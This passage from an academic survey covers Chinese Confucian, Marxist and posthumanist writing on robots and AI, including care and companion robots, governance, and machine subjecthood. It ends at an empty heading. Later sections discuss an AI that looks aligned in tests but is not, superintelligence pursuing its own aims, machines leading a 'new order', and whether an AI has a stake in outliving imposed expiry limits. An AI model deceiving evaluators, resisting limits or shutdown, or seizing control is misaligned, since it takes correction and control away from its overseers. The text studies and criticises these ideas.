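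Kim and Strudler say that people have duties in their dealings with robots, and that a team's purpose must include a good life for its robot members as well as its human ones. They also think a robot could hold authority over people if it was competent, it worked for everyone's benefit, and the people could object. But the robot would have no special standing to complain when somebody mistreats it. Their basketball example makes this seem less important than it is, because a missed pass hurts the whole team. If the team finds it useful to torment one member, that member needs some way to object on its own behalf.

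Confucian sources suggest that both sides of a relationship have duties. Mencius told a king that if a ruler treats his ministers like dirt, they will regard him as an enemy. Di Toro stresses that the five basic Confucian relationships are unequal but reciprocal, so a father who expects respect must also love, raise and educate his son. A role with duties on only one side would reproduce these relationships poorly.

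The claim that rights turn people into opponents is also doubtful. Kim and Strudler give the example of someone who refuses to wash the dishes by telling a spouse, "I have a right not to." That would be a bad sign, but spouses have many legal rights against each other and hardly think about them in a happy marriage. The rights are there for when the marriage fails. Kim and Strudler themselves would return to rights where people are strangers and do not form a team. Relations with robots can break down too, so if robots ever become beings that can be wronged, they will need rights most when the teamwork has ended.

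### Robots that rebuke people

In *Confucian robot ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) propose that robots advise the people they work with much as an honest minister advises his ruler, which sometimes means telling them they are wrong. They see this role-based approach as an alternative to deontological and utilitarian ethics, which have run into both philosophical and computing problems. In their view, a robot could help its human teammates become better people.

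Zhu, Williams and Jackson (2020) develop the idea in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, starting from studies suggesting that robots that use language can change people's shared norms by how they respond to violations. If a pupil tells a classroom robot to delete a rival's project and the robot simply asks which file, the other pupils may conclude that such requests are normal. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to object, if necessary by blaming the person.

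The robot might object by telling the pupil that destroying other people's work is wrong, which appeals to a general rule, or that a good classmate would not do this, which appeals to a role. Early experiments suggested that moral messages based on some ethical frameworks work only if people can reflect on them afterwards. Researchers then ran a new version of the test with 119 participants, varying the opportunity for reflection more precisely. They defined reflection as thinking critically about what the robot had said and how it related to one's own relationships and moral surroundings. They found that this opportunity was critical to the robot's success whichever ethical framework its message used.

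This is encouraging for Confucians in one respect, since they have always treated self-examination as the way to become good. One of Confucius's disciples said that he examined himself every day on whether he had been faithful to others. But the result doesn't favor role-based messages over rule-based ones, which needed reflection just as much. The experiment also tested only whether a message influences people, and a person can be persuaded on one occasion without becoming any better. One experiment with 119 people cannot show whether years of such reminders would improve anyone's character.

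People may also react differently to being shamed. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that English-speaking philosophers and psychologists mostly presume that shame is destructive, whereas Confucian philosophy connects it with moral growth. She sees robots as a useful way to study the disagreement. The effect of a colleague's scolding depends on old grudges and competition for jobs, but an experimenter can make a robot deliver the same words in the same tone to everyone.

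It is less clear that a robot should rebuke people. If Ho is right that robots have no goodwill to express, a rebuke from one may seem even more out of place than unwanted comfort. But a roadside display that shows drivers their speed has no goodwill either, and few drivers find it inappropriate. A robot that only pointed out the problem would be like the display, but one that said it was disappointed would imply a relationship it did not have.

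Liu's newer rules would also limit how strongly a robot could object. She wants robots to be humble and respectful, and never insolent or defiant. Her robot could refuse to delete the project and explain why, but a rebuke meant to shame the pupil would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

### Care robots and the duties of children

Liu's first rule requires a robot to fulfil its role but does not specify which roles people should give robots. Many Confucians think some roles should remain with humans, and they disagree most about marriage and care for parents.

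Liu leaves filial piety out of her rules. She argues that it belongs to the natural human family, and that a robot with a child's devotion to its designer or owner could be very dangerous. A care robot should be respectful and reliable with everyone it looks after, without acting as anyone's child.

It remains unclear whether a real son can meet his duty by buying the robot. Confucius complained that people in his day called it filial piety to feed their parents. They fed their dogs and horses too, he said, and he asked what the difference was if they showed no respect. By that standard, a son who sends a robot and stops visiting has neglected his duty even though he has provided food and medicine, but one who lets the robot do the laundry so that he can spend the afternoon talking with his mother may be fulfilling it better than before.

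Xu Hanhui (2024) similarly argues in *性爱工具而非完美伴侣* ("Sexual Tools Rather Than Perfect Partners") that robots should take over routine tasks so that professional carers have more time to get to know the people they look after. Xu says that manufacturers design many care robots to eventually replace human carers completely. Replacing them might make care cheaper, but for an old person who lives alone, the carer may be the last human contact.

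This is good advice if care homes follow it, but a manager under pressure to cut costs might instead use the saved time to give each carer twice as many residents. Liu Haijun's account of the owner and the shorter working day would lead us to expect this. Whether the robot supports the relationship or replaces it then depends less on its design than on how the home assigns its staff.

Seok reports a stronger objection from several Confucian writers, who doubt that a machine programmed to serve can form caring relationships. If they are right, giving the robot better manners would not change that. But an old man might not need his robot to care about him when it lifts him out of the bath. He might even prefer a machine for that, because he would be embarrassed to have his daughter do it.

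### Robots as spouses

Fang Xudong, who had worried that Liu's robots would be callous, published a Confucian defence of companion robots in 2024. Qiu and Cheng (2025) summarise his case in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* Fang says the traditional "wifely virtue" consists of gentleness, obedience and loyalty, and that engineers could program all three. Critics have long accused Confucianism of oppressing women by demanding their obedience. Fang thinks that demanding obedience from a machine degrades nobody, because a machine is already an object.

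Fang's critics answer that he has misunderstood what a wife is. Wang Pei says Fang removes obedience from the human relationship it belonged to, and that Fang's view is closer to individualism than to Confucianism. Chen Ming argues that wifely virtue served to continue life through children, which a robot cannot bear. Qiu and Cheng add that, according to early Confucian texts, husbands should respect their wives. In the *Book of Rites*, Confucius says that the wise kings of old always did so. The doctrine that a husband should guide his wife became established only later, under the Han dynasty.

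Qiu and Cheng raise three main objections of their own to a robot spouse. First, it leads its user to deceive himself, because he wants to believe that it understands him while knowing that it is a machine. This violates the Confucian ideal of sincerity, in which outward conduct expresses what a person really thinks and feels. Second, they argue, like Chen, that it cannot continue the family line. Third, they argue that calling a product a "companion" goes against Confucius's principle that names should match reality, because the product cannot understand fidelity and its manufacturer can copy or reset it.

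The argument about children would also rule out couples who marry at seventy and many younger couples who will never have children, but few Confucians today would say that these couples are not really married. The charge of self-deception applies only to users who organise their lives around the belief that a robot loves them. Others might enjoy talking to a robot much as a reader can cry over a novel without believing that its heroine exists.

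Xu has a better argument, about how a partnership affects the people in it. Confucians think that we learn virtues such as respect and patience by dealing with people who have needs of their own. A robot that comes when its owner calls and puts up with his every mood doesn't teach him these virtues. Much of its appeal is that he doesn't need to think about its welfare. The perfect obedience that Fang recommends in his defence therefore makes the robot unsuitable as a spouse.

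Some of these scholars would accept household robots or limited uses of sex robots. Qiu and Cheng would allow robots as household helpers, and hope they could relieve women who do most of the housework on top of a job. Xu accepts sex robots as tools for treatment and for people with special needs, such as elderly widowers. Xu would also accept their temporary use by couples when one partner cannot have sex, but thinks everyday use would probably bring a third party into the marriage. Fan Ruiping, whose book Xu is discussing, sympathises with disabled old people who use such robots, but says a good society would also give them chances to meet other people.

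Weng Ruoyu, whom Xu also discusses, is stricter. Confucius is said to have cursed whoever first made human-shaped figures to bury with the dead, and Weng concludes that giving a sex robot a human form is disrespectful to humanity. But if the human form itself were the problem, Weng would also have to object to shop mannequins and to the dolls that student nurses practise on. The insult more plausibly lies in making something that looks like a person in order to use it without any of the respect a person deserves.

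## Attempts to combine Confucian and Marxist views

Confucian and Marxist authors seldom engage with each other, but a few draw on both traditions to decide how people should live with AI.

### Why authors join the two traditions

One reason for these attempts is political. In 2021, Xi Jinping, General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, used the Party's centenary to call for integrating the basic tenets of Marxism with "fine traditional Chinese culture". A Central Committee resolution adopted the formula later that year, as Ma Qiuli and Zhang Yonghuai (2023) recount in *"三重六维"* ("Three Layers and Six Dimensions"). Scholars at state universities have had an incentive to write about it since. But the idea of combining the two traditions is much older. In the 1920s, the writer Guo Moruo published a story in which Marx visits the temple of Confucius and comes to see him as a comrade.

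In *Speech at the Meeting on Cultural Inheritance and Development*, Xi (2023) says that integrating the two should create a new culture, not merely set them side by side. He also insists on the guiding role of Marxism in ideology, so the two do not have equal standing.

The philosophical reason for combining the two traditions is that, in both, social relations make people who they are. Xi says that Marxists understand the human essence through social relations, while Chinese culture defines people by their ties to family, country and the world.

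This shared view can affect design. Some engineers would let each owner decide how a self-driving car behaves in a dilemma. The political theorist Daniel Bell and Bella Pei Wang, the critic of AI friendship, object to this in their book *Just Hierarchy* (2020). As Qin Zhu explains in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they reason that a considerate owner whose car always gives way will keep losing out to reckless owners and become less considerate, so they would make every car give way by default. A Marxist could easily agree, since the argument rests on the idea that the arrangements people live under partly shape their conduct.

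### "Governing technique by the Way"

In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* (2026), Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, make the most detailed attempt to use both traditions. They try to separate what AI can do from what it should do. From Marxism they take the claim that labour created human beings and still makes them human. They conclude that people should use machines to escape harmful work, but not all work. A society that did no work would lose the ability to run itself, and might be unable to change course if its machines damaged it.

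Wang Qian and Zhang Wei test this on a story from the *Zhuangzi* about Cook Ding, who carves oxen so skilfully that the work refreshes him. He tells his lord that he cares about the Way, which goes beyond technique. Wang and Zhang imagine a "smart knife" that detects every joint and cuts better than he does. If only the worker, the tool and the ox matter, the knife is better. But they also count health, social life, morality and the environment. The knife is expensive to make and repair, and it is efficient only if trucks keep bringing cattle to one slaughterhouse and taking the meat away again. The cook already does the job well, and the work is good for him. They use "governing technique by the Way" to mean judging a technique by its place in this larger whole.

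If the knife became cheap and portable, the objections about cost would disappear, and the only remaining objection would be that the work is valuable to the person who does it. It is very valuable to Cook Ding, but workers in a modern slaughterhouse may make the same cut thousands of times a day, and many would gladly let the knife do their job if they could keep their wages. A Marxist would first ask who would own the knife, but Wang Qian and Zhang Wei do not address this question.

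Their next two principles are putting people first and following nature. The first covers dignity, health and all-round development. The second includes protecting natural human capacities such as sight, feeling and face-to-face contact, and they would ban inventions that damage these capacities. They accept care robots, but not as a reason for old people to see fewer visitors or for children and carers to shirk their duties.

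Wang Qian and Zhang Wei's last principle is the unity of virtue and happiness, by which they mean that people may pursue benefits, but not by doing wrong. They don't use it to predict that good people will prosper, which is often false. They also describe a useful warning sign, which is when a company earns a lot from a new AI service that is no safer or more convenient for its users, yet keeps asking them for personal information and for promises not to hold the company liable.

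The principles can conflict. A robot might protect an old man's dignity by letting him stay in his own home, but also make his family feel that they need not visit. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei do not rank the principles. They want engineers and ethicists to assess such products together before release, and regulators to adjust the rules as problems appear. They reason that engineers, managers and officials tend to stress benefits, while outsiders who stress morality may not understand the technology well enough to find the real problem.

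They are less convincing when they argue that AI can never replace the human "heart-mind" (*xin*), the capacity to grasp a situation as a whole. They say AI imitates only part of the brain's left hemisphere and the slow reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "System 2". But neural networks are especially good at recognising patterns quickly, which is closer to Kahneman's fast "System 1". AlphaGo, for example, used a network to pick out promising moves before calculating further. The four principles do not depend on this claim, because an AI with excellent intuition would raise the same questions about the people who use it.

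### What "people-centred" means

Tu and Zhu (2026), in *The Civilizational Narrative of the Governance Logic*, published in a journal of South China Normal University, derive "people-centred" AI governance from historical materialism, Marx's theory that changes in how people produce things drive changes in society. They begin with the needs of "real and historical humans" rather than abstract human nature. This matters because, as they say, AI both enables people and replaces them. A translation program may enable a shopkeeper to sell abroad and replace the translator she would have hired. Describing the program only as a benefit to "humanity" would leave out the translator's lost income.

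Tu and Zhu look at the history of invention and at the present uses and possible futures of technology. They describe people-centred governance more as reflection on how a civilisation should govern its inventions than as a practical method. Such reflection can draw a ministry's attention to the translator, but the ministry still has to decide what to do for her.

Their Chinese phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, means roughly "taking human beings as the root". The *ren* here is the ordinary word for a person, not the virtue of humaneness, which is written with a different character. The phrase appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of political writings, as advice to rulers who want to become powerful. In his speech, Xi matches a related Confucian idea, that the common people (*min*) are the foundation of the state, with the Party's principle of putting the people first. But a king can treat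 the people as the foundation of his state without letting them govern it. Xi partly recognises this difference when he says that Marxism helped to transform the old idea into the modern pursuit of democracy.

Other authors explain "people-centred" without drawing on Confucius. Tang Xiuhua and Yang Yan's *人工智能时代人的解放的历史机遇、现实挑战与实践路径* ("Historical Opportunities, Real Challenges and Practical Paths for Human Emancipation in the Age of AI", 2026) connects the term with freeing labour, distributing wealth fairly and overcoming alienation. In *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, Cheng and Gong worry more about AI itself. They think large models are giving rise to a new kind of intelligent entity, in "species-level antagonism" with humanity. Liu Fangxi would answer that talk of a new species distracts people from the companies that own the models.

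People with different concerns about AI could all call those concerns "people-centred". If a hospital replaced its night nurses with robots, someone who shares Cheng and Gong's worry would ask whether humans can still overrule the machines. Tang Xiuhua and Yang Yan would want to know what happens to the nurses and who keeps the savings, while a Confucian might ask whether anyone will sit with a frightened patient at night. The hospital could address any one of these concerns while ignoring the others. Chinese AI regulations also use the phrase, so its vagueness has practical consequences.

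### Confucian communism

In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, an essay for Georgetown University's Berkley Center, Bell (2026) uses "Confucian Communism" to mean China's mainstream political culture, which is officially Marxist but increasingly draws on Confucian values for legitimacy. Confucians and communists both want to free people from material necessity, he says, but they differ on what people should do with that freedom. Confucians value humane and harmonious relations, beginning with the family, while communists value creative work and want machines to do the labour that society needs.

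Bell applies these ideals to several machines. A self-driving car would give a Confucian passenger time to chat with her family, and a communist passenger time to paint. Confucians would accept an AI teacher only where no human teacher is available, because they want teachers to set an example, earn their pupils' trust and eat, drink and sing with them after class. Communists would welcome an AI that helps composers improve their music, as long as it does not displace or discourage human creativity.

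One of Bell's examples is the robot caregiver. Suppose a potter looks after her mother, who has had a stroke, and a robot could save her four hours a day by doing the lifting, washing and laundry. Confucians would tell her to accept the robot so that she could spend the time saved with her mother, and communists would tell her to accept it so that she could do creative work. Bell's own example of creative work is cooking magnificent meals, so the potter could satisfy both by cooking one with her mother.

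If she spends all four hours at her potter's wheel and sees her mother only in passing, she is living well by the communist ideal as Bell describes it. But a Confucian would say she is neglecting her mother, even if her pots are good.

The mother might also come to believe that the robot loves her. Bell's Confucians fear this illusion, and he suggests making the robot ugly rather than cute. Qin Zhu points out that some robots, such as those that work with autistic children, need human features to do their job. Ugliness also may not prevent attachment, since soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save military robots. Bell gives no communist objection to the attachment, but a Marxist could object that if the mother loves the robot, the company that rents it out can keep raising the price.

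Bell doesn't discuss who owns the robot because he takes his communist ideal from "higher communism", the final stage of Marx's future society, when private ownership of the means of production has already ended. But the potter does not live in that society, and if she has to take a second job to pay for the robot, she won't have time for her mother or her pottery.

Bell and Wang do discuss power in a summary of their book posted on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, where they say that humans should treat machines as masters treat slaves. They reject Marx's expectation that the state will wither away, because they think people will always need a strong state to deal with malevolent AI. But a state strong enough to control such an AI could also use AI against its own citizens, and Bell and Wang admit a large gap between the ideal of a ruling party that serves the people and the reality in China.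 Their comparison with slavery also assumes that machines have no feelings, so Peng's conscious AI, if it ever existed, would have good reason to object to being treated as a slave.

### Inherited roles

The traditions are harder to reconcile if we ask why the potter, and not her brother, was looking after their mother. In *The German Ideology* (written 1845–46), Marx and Engels wrote that property began in the family, where wife and children were the husband's slaves. They hoped for a society in which someone could hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon without becoming a hunter or a fisherman. On this view, inherited roles come from how a class society divides labour, and people can leave them behind when that division ends. Yang Xuegong's reading of Marx, in which social relations grow out of practice, supports this view.

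Confucians think people first learn to be good through their roles in the family. A daughter who learns to respect her parents, for example, can later extend that respect to others. In *马克思主义与儒家终极关怀比较探析* ("A Comparison of Ultimate Concern in Marxism and Confucianism"), Li Xianghai (2015) contrasts the aims of Marxism and Confucianism, although he thinks the two fit together. Marxists seek the emancipation and free development of every person, while Confucians ask people to be grateful for the sources of their lives and to repay them through filial duty to heaven, society and ancestors.

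An engineer building a "people-centred" care robot could follow either the Confucian or the Marxist view. A robot designed on Confucian lines might remind the daughter of the person it cares for that she has not visited since Sunday. A Marxist might object that the robot never reminds her brother, and combine the robot with well-paid public carers so that nobody's birth or sex decides who does the work. Both designs would be "people-centred", since both views put people before profit and machines. But the term obscures a disagreement about whether people flourish by fulfilling the roles they were born into or by becoming free to leave them.

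Confucians also disagree about how unequal these roles should be. According to *Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism*, Sor-hoon Tan denies that the Confucian social order is inherently hierarchical, while Bell and Wang and Tongdong Bai defend some forms of hierarchy. Bell and Wang justify hierarchy in the family only if the roles shift over time, as when a son who once obeyed his father makes decisions for him when the father is old. This helps the young, who will one day be old, but does less for a daughter-in-law whose duties come from her sex. Qin Zhu reports a similar worry that role ethics may reinforce oppressive roles, and notes that Bell himself thinks roles need more fundamental moral principles to justify them.

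In *马克思主义与儒学的会通何以可能* ("How the Integration of Marxism and Confucianism Becomes Possible"), He Zhonghua (2018) makes the best case for compatibility. He Zhonghua accepts that the two traditions mostly clash in what their followers consciously believe, but argues that they meet at a deeper level. Confucianism is premodern and Marxism looks beyond modern society, so they can meet through the "negation of the negation", in which a later stage of history recovers something from an earlier one in a new form. Capitalism broke up many village and family ties, and communism could restore the mutual care they provided, without landlords or patriarchs.

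He Zhonghua also compares communism with the Confucian ideal of "great unity", which the *Book of Rites* describes as an age when people did not treat only their own parents as parents and did not hoard goods for themselves. This ideal is closer to public care for the old than to leaving all the care to one daughter. But the same passage gives men their proper work and women their homes, so even this society keeps inherited roles.

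Some authors think each tradition can change the other. Li Xianghai believes Marxism can correct faults in traditional culture. *现代新儒家仁学与中国马克思主义政治哲学的当代建构* ("Modern New Confucian Thought on Ren and the Contemporary Construction of Chinese Marxist Political Philosophy"; Feng Bo, 2023) proposes humaneness, rather than justice, equality or freedom, as the moral basis of a "Confucian Marxist" political philosophy. But humaneness may be too weak to support a Marxist criticism of ownership, because a mill owner can treat his workers kindly and still keep the mill.

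A more promising combination would use Marxist criticism to remove compulsion from Confucian roles. If working hours were short and public care was good, the potter and her brother could visit their mother because they loved her, and both traditions would approve. The traditions would still disagree if the brother was free to visit but preferred to go fishing. A Confucian would say he was failing as a son, while the Marxist ideal of free development gives no clear reason to blame him. Whoever programmed the mother's robot would then have to decide whether it should call him.

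## Arguments for treating machines as partial or equal subjects

Authors who draw on both Confucius and Marx mostly ask how people should use machines, but some Chinese philosophers of technology ask whether machines are already partial subjects or might one day be subjects on equal terms with humans. These philosophers share journals with the Marxists. Four of their papers appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which has the same name as Engels's manuscript, and a reply to one of their proposals appeared in 2026 in the same university journal as *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject*.

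Their arguments rely little on labour, however. They reason mainly from phenomenology, which studies how the world appears to someone living in it, functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles, and posthumanism, which denies that humans have a fixed essence or rank above everything else.

### Duan's quasi-subject

In 2017, Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that AI has no will of its own and so can be at most a quasi-subject. His model groups AI with its designers and treats controllers and users separately.

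Suppose a supermarket's pricing program doubles the price of bottled water when a flood cuts off the town's supply. Customers see only a machine raising a price. In Duan's model, the supermarket is responsible for letting the program set prices in an emergency, and the designers are responsible for leaving out an upper limit. The model describes the program's role separately because nobody typed in the new price, but it assigns the responsibility to people. It also shows that the supermarket and its customers have opposing interests, which the phrase "humans and machines" obscures.

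It is harder to apply when nobody could have expected what the program did. If the program learned from millions of sales to raise prices on the day pensions arrive, the supermarket and the designers could both say they never chose this. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, approach the gap through phenomenology and reject the idea that functioning as an agent makes a robot a moral person. Duan could accept that and add the strict liability that Li and colleagues favour. The supermarket would then have to repay its customers even if nobody was at fault.

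### Machines that shape what people notice

Luo and Li give machines a larger role. They rely on the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technology affects morality by making some things more noticeable than others and by encouraging some actions and discouraging others. A fitness watch, for example, shows its owner the number of steps taken on a walk but nothing about the conversation, so the owner may start to leave slower friends behind.

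Luo and Li apply this to driver-assistance systems. The manufacturer tells drivers to supervise the car at all times, but a name like "Autopilot" and months of smooth driving make them less alert. After a crash, the company can cite its warning. Luo and Li argue that calling the system a mere tool hides how its design contributed to the accident. They want designers to work with the people affected to predict such effects, regulators to audit systems, and engineers to make sure humans can step in.

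These are good proposals, but people would carry out all of them. Luo and Li spread responsibility over a network of designers, users, technology and social surroundings, but the technology's own share is unclear. A speed bump also changes how people drive, and nobody holds it responsible. Luo and Li base the ethics of AI on its role as a mediator, not on any resemblance to a human subject, so their argument hardly needs the term "quasi-subject".

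Luo and Li's example of an emerging quasi-subject is Hangzhou's "City Brain", which adjusts traffic lights as traffic changes. It can revise its methods, but people gave it the goal of keeping traffic moving. Luo and Li also expect that if a superintelligent system came into conflict with humans, human ethics would no longer apply to it and machine moral subjects would lead a new order. This prediction is hard to reconcile with their stated aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable.

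Tian (2025), in *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents*, also uses phenomenological ideas but reaches the opposite conclusion. Tian compares how machines and bats are directed at things, and argues that AI agents lack subjectivity and so always remain equipment.

### A society of several intelligences

Functionalists would answer that whether a thing has a mind does not depend on what it is made of. Wang and Ma of Xiamen University explain this with a mousetrap in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023). Anything that turns free mice into caught mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue. Similarly, pain is any state that results from injury and causes reactions such as crying out. Nerve cells play this role in humans, and electronic states might play it in a machine. Wang and Ma conclude that AI could in principle be conscious.

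Wang and Ma then use John Searle's theory of social facts to argue that a conscious AI would be a moral subject. Searle also invented the Chinese room, which Yuan uses to deny that AI understands anything. In Searle's theory, a piece of paper is money because people collectively treat it as money. Wang and Ma say that humans are moral subjects because they declared themselves to be, which they could do because they are self-aware and act independently. An AI with the same abilities could make the same declaration, and Wang and Ma think it would be a moral subject from the moment it existed.

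But on Searle's theory, a declaration creates a social fact only if other people accept it, so an AI that declared itself a moral subject would need our agreement, just as a person can't become a judge merely by announcing it. If the AI would be a moral subject even without our agreement, the declaration is unnecessary. The slaves whom Odysseus hanged, for instance, were moral subjects although their society treated them as property. Wang and Ma's argument therefore depends on self-awareness and independent action, and they could have argued from these directly.

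Wang and Ma distinguish two possible futures. In a "homo-intelligence society", only one kind of advanced intelligence exists at a time, and each new kind destroys the old one in a zero-sum game. In a "hetero-intelligence society", several kinds live together and all can gain. Wang and Ma list nine possible kinds, including genetically enhanced people, humanoid robots, swarms of machines that are intelligent only as a group, and beings that exist only in virtual worlds. To reach the second future, they recommend new laws, independent ethics committees like those in medicine, and machines with compassion. They also want people to give up the principle that AI must only obey.

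They do not explain what a superintelligence would gain from living with us. Farmers and horses benefited from each other for centuries, but when tractors became cheap, farmers stopped keeping most of their horses. A compassionate superintelligence might protect us even if we were not useful to it, but to instill that compassion, humans would have to choose the machine's values, as in ordinary alignment.

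### Xia's argument against one-way alignment

Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that humans could choose the values of such a machine, and proposes value symbiosis as an alternative. He uses "the problem of value alignment" for the danger that a limited AI may follow an instruction too literally because it does not understand what the speaker meant, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. He uses "the problem of value symbiosis" for the danger that a superintelligence may understand the instruction and follow its own aims anyway.

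He mentions several moral objections to alignment. People disagree about values and change them over time, and a machine aligned to the dominant values could further marginalize people who don't hold them. But his main objection is technical and comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers would struggle with common sense.

Much of common sense is skill that nobody has written down. Xia's examples include how far to stand from a stranger in a lift and how a carer moves a patient gently. The carer learns by trying and by noticing when the patient stiffens. Developers commonly train AI by having people rate its answers, and Xia thinks this is far too crude to teach such skills.

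The other reason is that a machine has to know which facts matter at a given moment. Xia retells the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same trolley, so the first robot pulls out both and the bomb explodes. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still considering whether moving the trolley will change the colour of the room. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but runs out of time sorting them.

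Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because their bodies give them interests. A thirsty hiker notices a stream without first ruling out every leaf on the path. Xia concludes that a machine would also need a body, and a vulnerable one, to have common sense. He follows Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, who argue that things matter to living beings because living beings can die. They want a machine that produces and maintains itself, and that adjusts its behavior to what it needs to survive.

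Such a machine would develop values from its own life, so its designers could not simply give it theirs. If its values were hostile to people, it might threaten human survival, so in Xia's account solving the first problem creates the second.

The argument about common sense is much less convincing now. Language models without bodies can easily explain why the robot should leave the bomb behind, and they can complete long programming jobs that require ignoring most of the available information. Xia's point about gentle care is stronger, because text contains so little about how it feels to lift someone. But a robot might learn gentle care with better sensors and a lot of practice, and it is not obvious that it would also have to be able to die.

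Common sense is also only part of alignment, because knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Xia treats Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that turns the whole world into paperclips as another failure to understand an instruction. But Bostrom's machine might understand that nobody wanted this and still make paperclips, because that is its goal.

If engineers can give machines common sense without making them vulnerable, they have a good reason not to build the machines Xia describes. His question about living together would still matter, because an AI might acquire unwanted aims in another way, such as during ordinary training.

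### Mutual benefit and mutual recognition

Xia proposes two principles for living with machines that have their own values. One is mutual benefit, which means that humans and machines should each do well only if the other does.

One of Xia's proposals is to keep humans and machines in separate niches. In ecology, two species that need exactly the same resources cannot both last in one place, because one outcompetes the other. Xia would therefore have machines prefer dusty deserts while people live in sunny fields. He would also have machines carry bricks and sweep floors while humans write poems and do philosophy.

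The other is to give humans and machines complementary skills. Machines might process data, for example, while people generate the electricity that machines need. Xia adds that a superintelligence should not control the production of every resource or become more versatile than humans, because it could then do without them.

This arrangement would not stay mutual, because a superintelligence that can design a better solar panel will not need our electricity for long unless we stop it from building one. Somebody would also have to give the machines a liking for deserts, although Xia gave up on alignment because he thought such machines would form their own values. He also assigns the machines heavy and dangerous jobs because of what they are, much as a caste system does with people, even though he thinks they would have value in themselves.

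His second principle is mutual recognition, which means that humans and machines should each accept the other as valuable in itself as well as useful. Xia thinks shared interests are not enough, because people also fight over religion and politics, and for respect. The German philosopher Axel Honneth describes many social conflicts as struggles for recognition, and Xia expects similar struggles between humans and machines, and even between communities of machines with different values.

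Xia argues that recognition has to rest on something shared. To praise someone's poems, for example, we must share a culture in which poetry matters. He therefore wants machines that can empathise and share a world with us. He adapts the idea of "trans-subjectivity", a bridge between different cultural communities, from Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher who wanted AI to have a self-destruct program.

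This is a reasonable account of how respect grows, but it does not address how people should treat a machine community that values something terrible. Xia compares his view to Charles Taylor's "politics of difference", in which people respect what is particular to each group. That respect needs limits, or people would have to respect machines that valued human extinction.

Xia thinks alignment and symbiosis suit different stages of technology, and he declines to choose between them. He describes an "innovation-risk spiral", in which each solution brings a new danger, so that even successful symbiosis might leave humans idle and unnecessary. He says people can stop innovating or accept the spiral, but they must bear the consequences of their choice. Other possibilities would be to slow development or to ban only self-maintaining machines.

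### Reverse value alignment

Xia worries about future machines that develop their own values. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang (2026) think that AI may already be changing human values. They call this "reverse value alignment" and compare it to Hegel's account of a master who still gives orders but comes to depend on the slave who carries them out.

Sun and Wang describe three stages. The first is value deception, in which an AI appears aligned in tests when it is not, or a company advertises ethical standards it has not met, and people lower their guard. In the second, people hand over some of their authority to decide what matters. They phrase their questions to suit the machine and gradually start to think in its terms. The third is "reverse colonisation", in which people treat whatever a computer can calculate as more important than everything else. For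 instance, a school might drop its choir because its planning software can measure exam results but not singing.

None of this requires the AI to want anything. Sun and Wang say, plausibly, that people could cause it themselves by rushing to adopt AI. But their evidence supports the first stage better than the others. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which narrow training on computer code made an apparently aligned model behave badly in many other areas. This shows that alignment can be fragile, but not that human values are moving towards those of machines. To show that, researchers would have to track people's values over several years of using AI.

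Sun and Wang propose treating humans and AI as two subjects instead of one subject and its tool. They accept that AI is currently only a quasi-subject, and say that its equality with humans exists only at the level of ideas. They expect AI's influence to continue but become more visible, and so easier to govern. They also want tests of whether humans and AI keep the same intentions when they cooperate and when they come into conflict. They would include AI among the parties that society can supervise and punish.

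Making influence visible is useful. Registered lobbyists can still persuade ministers, but the public knows who they are. However, officials could demand the same openness from the companies behind an AI system without calling the system a subject.

The proposal also fits badly with Sun and Wang's own warning about "AI fetishism", a Marxist term close in meaning to the "reification" that *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* cautions against. If the school treated its software as a second subject, it would be harder to see who bought the software and decided what it should measure.

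### Equal standing and built-in limits

Sun and Wang do not want their second subject to become too powerful. They argue that human values come from living a limited life, and that designers wrongly imagine AI as having endless life and ability. They would therefore limit each system in four ways:

- *Time*: the system would lose effectiveness over time and finally stop working.
- *Ability*: designers would restrict what it can know and do.
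- *Resources*: it would have a ceiling on its size, computing power and use of data.
- *Influence*: regulators would watch its effect on society and keep its uses within bounds.

For the time limit, Sun and Wang suggest a decay function, which reduces a quantity over time. For example, a hospital could halve a program's weight in decisions each year. This could stop doctors from relying on an old program out of habit. But Sun and Wang would also allow the decay to affect the model itself. A diagnostic program that slowly gets worse could harm patients before anyone notices, so a fixed retirement date would be safer.

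A short life probably would not give AI human values either. Adult mayflies live for about a day and do not share our values. Sun and Wang themselves note that current AI models have shorter lives than people.

In Sun and Wang's framework, humans alone set the limits, and only the AI has to follow them. Whether this is compatible with equal standing depends on what "equal" means. Equals often accept limits, as when presidents leave office after a fixed term or rival states agree to reduce their weapons. But a president can vote on the rules, and both states give something up.

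Parents also limit their children, whose lives matter as much as their own. But they do it partly for the children's sake, and they expect the limits to end when the children grow up. No good parent would shorten a child's life to stop the child from becoming too influential.

If an AI has no interest in continuing to exist, an expiry date does not wrong it. Sun and Wang's limits are then ordinary safety engineering, and the idea of a second subject adds little. If an AI does have such an interest, designing it to die for our safety would need a very strong justification, and calling it an equal makes that justification harder to give. Sun and Wang can avoid contradiction by insisting that the equality exists only as an idea, but then only the limits have any practical effect.

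### A norm above symbiosis

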